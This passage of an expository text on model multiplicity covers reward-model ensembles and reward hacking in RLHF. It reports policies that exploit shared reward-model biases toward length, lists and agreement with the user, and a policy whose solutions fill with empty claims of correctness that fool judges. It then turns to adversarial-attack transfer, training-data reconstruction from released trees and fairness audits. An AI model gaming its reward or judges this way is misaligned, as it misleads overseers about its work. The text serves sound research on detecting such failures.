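Unlike the tabular models in the last section, reward models influence the data they will be used on, because developers train another model to get high scores from them. A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. They then use its scores to improve the responses of a second language model, the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

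Both methods create a distribution shift. The reward model was trained on ordinary responses but is now applied to responses selected for their high scores, including the ones it overrates. If scores keep rising while the responses get worse, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's responses differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

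RLHF usually limits the shift with a penalty. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. A small λ allows more optimisation and more reward hacking.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

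Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far equally accurate reward models diverge under this pressure. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the part of a large text collection that each run saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

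In the first task, TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts. In the second, Helpfulness, it replies as a digital assistant. In the third, XSum/NLI, it writes summaries that must be consistent with the source, and the reward model judges whether a summary follows from the text. The table shows average accuracy on held-out data and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Size of reward model | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
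|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million weights | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion weights | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

On these figures, a developer would have little reason to prefer one of the 25 to another. To see how they behave in use, Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of n responses and had the others score its picks. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored the picks lower than the model that had chosen them, and those from other pretraining runs scored them much lower still. The gap didn't disappear at larger sizes. Given 16 responses to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time. (Two random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common.)

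Eisenstein and colleagues sampled responses at intervals during RLHF on TL;DR and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Training reduced agreement between the models, especially when λ was small, and pairs from different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs from the same run.

A shared pretraining run can therefore hide reward hacking. Suppose a developer optimises a policy against one reward model and checks the result with another that was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The second model overrates many of the same responses, so the policy seems better than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that earlier work relied on such a check. That work used separate preference data for the two reward models but the same pretraining data, so it may have understated reward hacking.

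### What averaging gained

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined reward models in fives. Some ensembles had five different pretraining runs, and others had one pretraining run and five fine-tuning seeds. Combining scores takes some care, because preference data determine only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The standard model of preferences is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\bigr)$$

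where σ is the logistic function, so a difference of one point means a 73% chance of preference. One reward model could score every response to a prompt five points higher than another and make exactly the same predictions. The lowest or the median of their scores would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred on zero.

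The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scores the optimised response above one from the starting policy. For best-of-n on TL;DR with the largest members, single reward models had an average win rate of 85.3%. Averaging five members with different fine-tuning seeds raised it to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Averaging therefore removed about a seventh of the losses when the fine-tuning seeds differed and about a third when the pretraining seeds differed.

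The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those data, to judge which response was better. Its judgments also favoured the ensembles over single reward models. The advantage of ensembles whose members differed in pretraining over those whose members differed only in fine-tuning was significant for best-of-n on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. More cautious ways of combining scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, generally did no better than the plain mean.

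Reward hacking became visible under RLHF, which moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The larger reward model's scores began to fall while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and only at the smallest size with pretraining ensembles. PaLM-2 detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble members underestimates it.

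### Failures that averaging didn't prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits in the policies' writing after RLHF that no ensemble had stopped. On Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the responses from a policy trained on the pretraining ensemble or on any one of three of its five members. On TL;DR, the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the post. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whichever member supplied the reward.

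The preference data partly explain this. Preferred TL;DR summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and optimisation greatly amplified that slight preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a judge who simply favours length would reproduce 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of comparisons between chatbots. Any reward model trained on such data can gain accuracy by rewarding length. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Other preference models also show this bias, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) names both length and bullet points among the features that such models tend to overvalue.

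An ensemble may give no warning in such cases, because its members can agree even about responses far from their training data. Suppose five members have all learned from summaries of 20 to 40 words that slightly longer is slightly better. Given a summary of 80 words, they all extend the trend and give it similarly high scores, although none of them has ever seen a summary of that length. Disagreement measures how differently the members extrapolate, so here it is small, and subtracting the standard deviation of their scores barely lowers the reward.

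Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose that each of J members gives a response its true quality plus a shared error c plus an individual error u that is independent of the others. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

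If five ensemble members have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.2. Adding an error shared by all five, also with a variance of 1, raises this to 1.2. The expected disagreement among the members is 0.8 in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem cannot be solved using the scores alone. If every member scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. As with the cows on grass, only outside information can distinguish the two cases. A stronger judge can supply some, but the judge's errors then look like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside signals that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

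Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors cancel out on average, optimising against n of them approaches the best possible result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training converges on the policy that suits the biased average.

### A more optimistic result from the same year

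*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two months before *Helping or Herding?*, reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds, the kind that Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker. One cautious rule took the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracted a multiple of their variance from their mean.

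With either rule, quality didn't fall even when the ensemble chose among 12,500 responses. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were randomly flipped. Taking the plain mean led to overoptimisation with the flipped labels. In RLHF, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

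The two studies probably reached different conclusions mainly because their labels and final scores came from different sources. Coste and colleagues used no human labels in this experiment. A reward model with 7 billion weights, called the gold model, chose the preferred response in every training pair and also scored the final responses. If the gold model scored lists too highly, a policy that wrote nothing but lists would count as a success. The experiment could detect members' errors only where they disagreed with the gold model. The flipped labels added errors, but unlike a human preference for longer answers, random flips don't push every member towards the same property.

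Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and a judge not trained on them, and they also examined the responses directly. They trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores during training, when a policy may not yet have learned to exploit every weakness in the reward model. The amount of selection in best-of-n doesn't explain the difference in results, because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 responses.

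The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and that fine-tuning ensembles alone don't stop overoptimisation in RLHF. Coste and colleagues showed that an ensemble can protect against errors its members don't share, but their experiment couldn't reveal an error that the members shared with the gold model.

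### Different seeds and different concepts

The ensemble members in both studies differed in their random seeds, and neither study deliberately trained them to rely on different concepts, for example by training one to ignore length and another to ignore formatting. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with animal photos, networks that differed only in their seeds used concepts almost identically. Reward models may behave differently, but the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found look like shared reliance on a few easily named concepts. An ensemble whose members were built to differ in their reliance on length, lists and copying might have resisted these failures better.

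Such an ensemble would need members that differ in how they rely on the concepts that matter. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance in five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. To test the effect of length, they checked how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one on maths questions, first when the correct answer was concise and then when it was wordy. Wordiness affected all five, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa rewarded it. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, penalised it so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a longer correct one.

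Averaging models with opposite length biases could cancel part of the bias. It would also reduce accuracy here, because the older model did no better than chance on these questions when the answers were of normal length. Other biases had the same direction in all five models, so averaging cannot remove them. Every model scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Every model also favoured agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the models scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

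Fein and colleagues also tried to repair single models. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it. This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced the biases against hedging and towards answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

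*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that when developers suppress one spurious feature in a reward model, optimisation may shift to another, because reward models rely on several correlated ones. Suppressing length is most likely to shift it towards flattery and expressed confidence. Deliberately diverse models would face the same risk. An ensemble member trained to ignore length might rely on confidence instead, just as some of Ross and colleagues' networks went back to relying on the grey squares after a few rounds of penalties.

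Reward models differ more when they are built on different base models than when they differ only in random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with the same preference data and settings. They then had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. In an earlier pair of reward models from another developer, also trained on identical preferences, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

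The gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. The two came close together only after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. This fits the finding that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning. The lasting differences also make different base models a practical source of variety, since few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. But when two models differ over freedom and love, neither is obviously wrong, and averaging them may not bring the result closer to what people want.

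### Newer reward-model ensembles

Much of the later work has tried to make ensembles need fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes the main variants. Some put several output heads on one shared network, some give each member its own small adapters, and some average the members' weights into a single model. Others use a mixture of experts, in which different parts of one network specialise in different inputs. In one comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, ensembles of adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

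Ensemble members that share a network can still disagree a lot. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten heads on a single Gemma model gave substantially different scores to the same responses, and constant offsets between the heads didn't explain the differences. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, this disagreement shows that the heads' individual errors are large, but it doesn't measure the error they share. Variants built on one pretrained model also lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*.

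Another approach is to collect new preferences as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they gathered preferences on the current policy's responses, trained a new reward model and optimised again. Averaging the reward models from all rounds worked little better than using the latest one. Training a single reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best. Pooling probably helps because it adds labels for the kinds of response that optimisation produces, whereas an ensemble can only extrapolate to them.

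Ensembles did gain more from larger members. When Wolf and colleagues increased the reward models from 70 million to 160 million weights, averaging the rounds or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data. These models are still very small. The study also used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues to label the data and judge the results, so it has the same limitation.

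*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several generative and reward models with weights that depend on how good each one is and how strongly they are correlated. This is closer to choosing members for their diversity, but the experiments so far are a proof of concept.

### Whether separately built language models make the same mistakes

Developers also use general language models as judges, without fine-tuning them into reward models. Judges from different companies have different designs and training data, so their errors might differ more than those of five T5 models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers that over 350 models gave to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

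| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Random errors are a weak baseline for comparison, because question writers include tempting wrong options that would attract people too. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to err together. Shared errors still affect judging, because a judge that grades by its own answers marks a wrong response as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In these data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

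Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here c_observed is how often two models agree, weighted by their probabilities for each option, and c_chance is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

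Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges in their study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. They also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

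They also found that a strong model learning from a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. Jain and colleagues' edge and patch networks had helped each other in a similar way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of correlation into a number of independent votes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

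$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise that number to at most about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses as reward models do, the equivalent number of independent votes was 2.0.

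The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a user would need labelled data to know which judge was best. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far less often than nine independent judges would be. The correct answers were set by a majority of 100 people, and two-thirds of the items were chosen because people disagreed about them moderately or strongly, so some of the judges' errors are debatable.

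A panel that is no more accurate than its best member could be harder to exploit. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this by training a small Qwen model on school maths problems. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assertions that the answer must be right.

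Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators from different families: the Qwen model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the policy found phrases that most evaluators accepted. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator was shown the correct answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it was shown 1%. All the evaluators were small, and stronger ones may be harder to exploit.

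## Switching models after an attack, and the privacy cost of keeping many

Training a policy against a reward model uncovers the reward model's errors as a side effect, but attackers look for a model's errors on purpose. They might alter a few pixels in a photo, or one entry on a loan application, until the model gives the answer they want. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

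An institution that has kept several equally accurate models from its Rashomon set can respond to an attack by replacing the deployed model with another, without retraining. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this reactive robustness in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The institution notices the attack through falling accuracy, an audit or complaints. Security researchers had already proposed rotating models. *MTDeep* (2017) pointed out that rotation helps only if an attack that works on one model fails on the others, and found that even networks with different designs had this property only weakly.

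Hsu and colleagues mainly study small decision trees, which badly need such a fallback. In one test, the researchers attacked each tree in three Rashomon sets separately, flipping at most one yes-or-no feature per person. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

### Why a replacement has to disagree

Let f̂ be the attacked model and f a possible replacement. L is a model's error rate on the attacked inputs, and H is the share of those inputs on which the two models give different answers. Whenever f is wrong about an input, either f̂ is wrong too or the two disagree, so L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + H. The same argument with the models swapped gives L(f̂) ≤ L(f) + H, and together

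$$|L(f) - L(\hat f)| \le H(f, \hat f)$$

Suppose an attack raises f̂'s error to 80%. A replacement that disagrees with f̂ on 10% of the attacked inputs still has an error of at least 70%. A replacement with an error of 20% would have to disagree with f̂ on at least 60% of them.

Disagreement is necessary but not sufficient, because it can go the wrong way. With two classes, let a be the share of attacked inputs that only f gets right, and b the share that only f̂ gets right. Then H = a + b, but

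$$L(f) = L(\hat f) - a + b$$

If the two models disagree only on the 20% of inputs that f̂ still gets right, switching raises the error from 80% to 100%. With more than two classes, the models can also disagree by giving different wrong answers.

The disagreement also has to occur on the attacked inputs, but before an attack the institution can measure it only on ordinary data. In the bird example, Models A and C use the bird and Model B uses the background, but on ordinary photos A disagrees as often with B as with C. Someone who retouched the birds to fool A would probably fool C as well, but not B.

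### The linear case

For linear models, Hsu and colleagues can calculate how far an attack carries over. A linear model with weights w scores an example x as wᵀx and predicts the class from the sign. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin y·wᵀx is positive when the model is right. An attacker who can move each example a distance η does the most damage to a model with weights ŵ by moving it directly against ŵ. The margin of another model w then becomes

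$$y\,w^{\top}x - \eta\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and ŵ. For two weight vectors of equal length, a replacement at 60° loses half as much margin as the attacked model, and one at 90° loses none. With the exponential loss e^(−margin) and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies a model's loss by e^(η cos θ). For η = 1, this is 2.7 at 0°, 1.6 at 60° and 1 at 90°.

The angle between two models' weight vectors reflects differences in the concepts they rely on better than prediction disagreement does. If the features are on the same scale, models that rely on different features have weight vectors that point in different directions. Suppose income and savings both predict repayment well, and one model uses only income while another uses only savings. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so an attack on the first leaves the second's margins unchanged. If only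 income were useful, every accurate model would point in nearly the same direction, and switching models would give little protection. Two models can also disagree just because one has a stricter cut-off. Hsu and colleagues note that this kind of disagreement probably gives no protection, since the weight vectors still point the same way.

### Accuracy after switching

The main experiments used six tabular datasets about people, including COMPAS and FICO. For each dataset, an algorithm listed every small decision tree whose loss, including a penalty for size, was within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best tree's. The sets ranged from about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees. Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree with altered examples, then gave the same examples to all the other trees.

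Trees that disagreed more often with the best tree on ordinary data were generally more accurate under attack. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. It was weaker on the other two, which contain census and bank-marketing data. On those two, some trees made exactly the same predictions as the attacked tree on ordinary data and still did well under attack, presumably because they tested different features. Choosing replacements by how often their predictions differ on ordinary data can therefore miss useful ones.

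Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. Hsu and colleagues attacked the best network with increasing strength and each time picked the member with the lowest loss on the attacked data. The stronger the attack, the less this member's predictions resembled the original network's. The threshold for "equally good" was loose, allowing a member's loss to be up to 80% higher than the best network's on two of the datasets and 50% higher on the third.

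The test most relevant to concept reliance used the ten concept bottleneck models that Feng and colleagues had trained on animal photos. Hsu and colleagues attacked each model in turn by changing every pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255, then tested the other nine on the altered photos.

| | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Attacked model | 44.0% | 85.6% |
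| Average of the other nine | 61.7% | 90.5% |

Switching models regained 17.7 of the 53.3 points lost, so about two-thirds of the damage transferred, although Hsu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer. All ten models share a frozen backbone, so an attack that disrupts it affects all of them. The experiment doesn't include ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, so it can't show how much of the recovery came from the different concepts.

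On ordinary photos, two of these models can disagree at most 5.5% of the time, because each is wrong on only 2.7%. The bound implies that the attacked model and its replacement disagreed on at least 17.7% of attacked photos on average. Most of the disagreement that made switching useful therefore could not be seen before the attack.

The figures for the nine other models are averages, so they show what an institution could expect from switching to one at random. In several other tests, Hsu and colleagues report results for the model that did best on the attacked data, which they could identify because they knew the correct answers. An institution would need labels for some of the attacked inputs to identify that model, much as users of DivDis need labels to choose a head.

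### Attacks on several models at once

An attacker who has seen several models can look for inputs that fool all of them. Hsu and colleagues tested this on sets of up to ten trees, each chosen to disagree as much as possible with those already in the set. They searched exhaustively for input changes that would fool every tree. As the set grew, the attack became weaker against each tree, because fewer changes worked on all of them. The joint attack did less damage to the best tree than an attack on that tree alone, but more damage to the set as a whole.

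If two linear models are at right angles, an attacker can best fool both by moving each example in the direction halfway between theirs. This reduces each model's margin by 1/√2, or 71%, as much as an attack on that model alone would. With k models at right angles to one another, the share is 1/√k, so a joint attack on ten models would have 32% of the full effect on each. Diversity therefore weakens a joint attack, but a stronger attacker can make up for this.

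The exhaustive search was too slow for more than ten trees, and Hsu and colleagues know of no efficient method. They also measured accuracy only on trees that the attack had targeted, whereas an institution would want to switch to a tree that the attacker hasn't seen. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that adversarial examples are more likely to fool an unknown model if the attacker builds them on more models, and on more diverse ones, so a diverse set is a better defence while it remains secret.

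### How small a shift the stability theorem covers

Hsu and colleagues also consider ordinary distribution shift, and prove that a Rashomon set is stable if the shift is small. The theorem applies when the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not, and when the loss lies between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at most ε²/8, every model whose loss was within ε/2 of the best model's before the shift is within ε of the best afterwards.

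The proof uses the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. A shift with total variation distance d can change any model's expected loss by at most d. By a standard inequality, d ≤ √(KL/2), so the limit of ε²/8 on the KL divergence gives d ≤ ε/4. In the worst case, the model's loss rises by ε/4 and that of its best rival falls by ε/4, which widens the gap between them from ε/2 to ε.

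For ε = 0.03, the limit on the KL divergence is 0.0009/8, or about 0.00011. In the Waterbirds training photos, bird and background match 95% of the time. If backgrounds became random, they would match 50% of the time, a shift of

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx 0.49$$

This is over 4,000 times the limit. The theorem would cover a drop in the share of matching photos from 95% to about 94.7%, so it guarantees nothing about what happens when a spurious concept fails. In this example the set isn't stable, because Model B would do no better than guessing and would drop out of any reasonable Rashomon set.

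The proof does not assume diversity, so it also holds for a set of nearly identical models. The theorem also concerns only how a model performs relative to the best one, so a shift could make every member less accurate without violating it.

A second version of the theorem covers changes to the training data. If K of the n rows change, every model in the old set is also in the new one once the tolerance grows by 2K/n. Hsu and colleagues checked this on four datasets by removing some rows, duplicating others and flipping about half of the duplicates' labels. With the wider tolerance, every original tree remained in the set. With the tolerance fixed at 0.03, some trees dropped out, but more than 80% remained even when 6% of the rows had changed. The fixed-tolerance result is more useful because, at 6%, the theorem's wider tolerance is 0.15, which would admit trees that are clearly not equally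 accurate.

### Reconstructing the training data from released trees

The structure of a single small tree can't reveal much. By the counting argument that Hsu and colleagues use, there are fewer than 2.5 × 10¹⁵ different trees with eight leaves and 15 yes-or-no features, so learning which one the algorithm chose conveys at most about 51 bits. A training set of 100 people with 15 features and a label can contain up to 1,600 bits. Each further tree can reveal more if it differs from those already released.

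The danger is greater if the trees include their class counts, which are the numbers of training examples of each class that reached each branch. Common software stores these counts in each tree. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) showed how to combine them. Its small example has four people, two in each class, and four yes-or-no attributes. The counts in one tree show that both people in the first class have "no" for the second and third attributes, and those in another show that the two people in the second class differ on the second attribute. A solver then searches for a table of people that fits every count in every tree.

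Ferry and colleagues recovered the training data perfectly from the deepest forests when each tree used every row exactly once. Most random forests train each tree on a random resample of the rows, which gives some protection by hiding how often the tree used each row. The trees in a Rashomon set lack this protection because they all use the same rows.

Hsu and colleagues ran this attack on Rashomon sets trained on 100 rows from each of the six datasets. They released up to 200 trees one at a time and measured the reconstruction error, the share of attributes the attacker gets wrong after matching the reconstructed rows to the real ones. A low error means the trees leaked a lot. They chose the trees in two ways, both starting with the best tree. The "closest" strategy added the trees that disagreed least with the best tree, and the "farthest" strategy added the trees that disagreed most with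 those already released.

On all six datasets, the farthest strategy led to a lower reconstruction error than the closest one, so more varied trees leaked more. But prediction disagreement doesn't fully explain the leakage. When Hsu and colleagues sorted the trees by their disagreement with the best tree and picked them at even intervals, the trees leaked more than under either strategy. Trees picked at random leaked about as much as those picked at even intervals. The researchers suggest that the closest and farthest strategies each concentrate on certain parts of the set. The smallest tree leaked less than the largest, but a collection of the smallest trees eventually leaked more than a collection of the largest.

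### Choosing how many models to release

As the number of selected trees grows, the best tree in the selection becomes more accurate under attack, but the reconstruction error falls, which weakens privacy. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the institution work out two limits on the number of trees and use the smaller. The first keeps the reconstruction error from falling more than 35% below a baseline for the dataset, and the second is the point where gains in robustness begin to level off.

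| Dataset | Privacy limit | Gains level off | Trees to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The 35% limit is only an illustration, and the numbers come from training sets of 100 rows. Still, the results differ widely between datasets, and on COMPAS adding a third tree exceeds the limit.

The trade-off also depends on the institution publishing every tree it keeps. Leakage depends on how many trees outsiders can inspect, so an institution that publishes one and keeps a thousand in reserve to switch to gets most of the robustness with little leakage. Frequent switching reduces this advantage because it exposes each deployed model in turn, but people who can only submit inputs and read the answers don't see the class counts that the attack uses. Removing the counts before publication would also block the attack in its present form.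 Ferry and colleagues leave an attack without counts to future work.

### Whether the set reveals who was in the data

In membership inference, unlike reconstruction, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Hsu and colleagues argue that releasing a Rashomon set needn't make membership inference easier. By their theorem on changed rows, replacing one person's record shifts the tolerance by only 2/n, so the sets with and without that person are nearly identical.

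This argument is good only for large datasets. 2/n is about 0.0003 for the 7,207 rows of COMPAS, but 0.02 for 100 rows, which is as large as the whole tolerance in the reconstruction experiment. The argument also covers only which trees are in the set, but a single record changes the counts inside every tree. Hsu and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker who can reconstruct the rows can also tell who was among them.

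Direct evidence on whether releasing more models weakens privacy is mixed. In tests on small neural networks, membership inference sometimes became more successful as the number of released models grew, but not steadily or on every dataset. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (2026) proves that leakage accumulates when developers expose several models trained on the same data. Those models aren't a Rashomon set, because they perform different tasks, such as estimating age and recognising facial expressions.

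The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the probability of any result by more than a set factor. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapted the reconstruction attack to forests with noisy counts. On COMPAS, with ten trees of depth five and a noise level that practitioners commonly regard as protective, the attack got 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with 21% for random guessing. Most forests that gave the attacker no advantage predicted no better than always giving the most common answer. The few exceptions mainly had one tree or 30. Releasing more trees didn't always help the attacker, because for a fixed overall privacy guarantee, each additional tree requires more noise in all of them.

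### If a regulator asks for the whole set

An institution therefore has good reason to refuse to publish its whole Rashomon set, because the trees could reveal information about people in the training data and attackers could prepare for every model the institution might switch to. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping a diverse set internally and disclosing only a few representative models.

These reasons for not publishing the models are weaker grounds for refusing a regulator who would inspect them confidentially. They also don't justify withholding every fact about the set. The institution could report how many models it found, how much their accuracy varies and how often their decisions conflict. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) show in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity* how to estimate standard measures of this kind in federated learning, where several organisations train models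 together without pooling their data.

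## Auditing a set of equally accurate models instead of one

A regulator who inspects a lender's deployed model can measure how much it relies on an applicant's postcode. The inspection doesn't reveal whether the lender could have predicted defaults equally well without postcodes, or whether next year's retrained model will depend on them. To find out, the regulator has to look at the other models in the Rashomon set.

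### The range of reliance among good models

Model class reliance, which Fisher and colleagues introduced in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, is the range of model reliance (MR, the factor by which scrambling a feature raises the loss) over the whole Rashomon set:

$$[\,\mathrm{MCR}_-,\ \mathrm{MCR}_+\,] = \Bigl[\,\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \mathrm{MR}(f)\Bigr]$$

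If the highest value is close to 1, no good model relies much on the feature, and the developer can drop it. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on it.

Suppose that half of a lender's borrowers repay. Savings indicate the right outcome for 90% of borrowers, and so does the postcode. The two make their mistakes independently, among repayers and defaulters alike. Of all the rules that use only these two columns, four tie for the lowest error:

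| Rule for approving a loan | Error | Error with postcodes scrambled | Reliance on postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are good | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Savings and postcode are both good | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Savings or postcode is good | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Postcode is good | 10% | 50% | 5 |

If the lender uses the first rule, an auditor who sees only that model will find a reliance of 1 and correctly conclude that it ignores postcodes. But reliance across the set ranges from 1 to 5, so the lender could switch to judging people entirely by postcode without any change in accuracy. The auditor should therefore check again after every retraining. If the lender used the fourth rule, the range would refute any claim that it needed to use postcodes, because the first rule is equally accurate without them.

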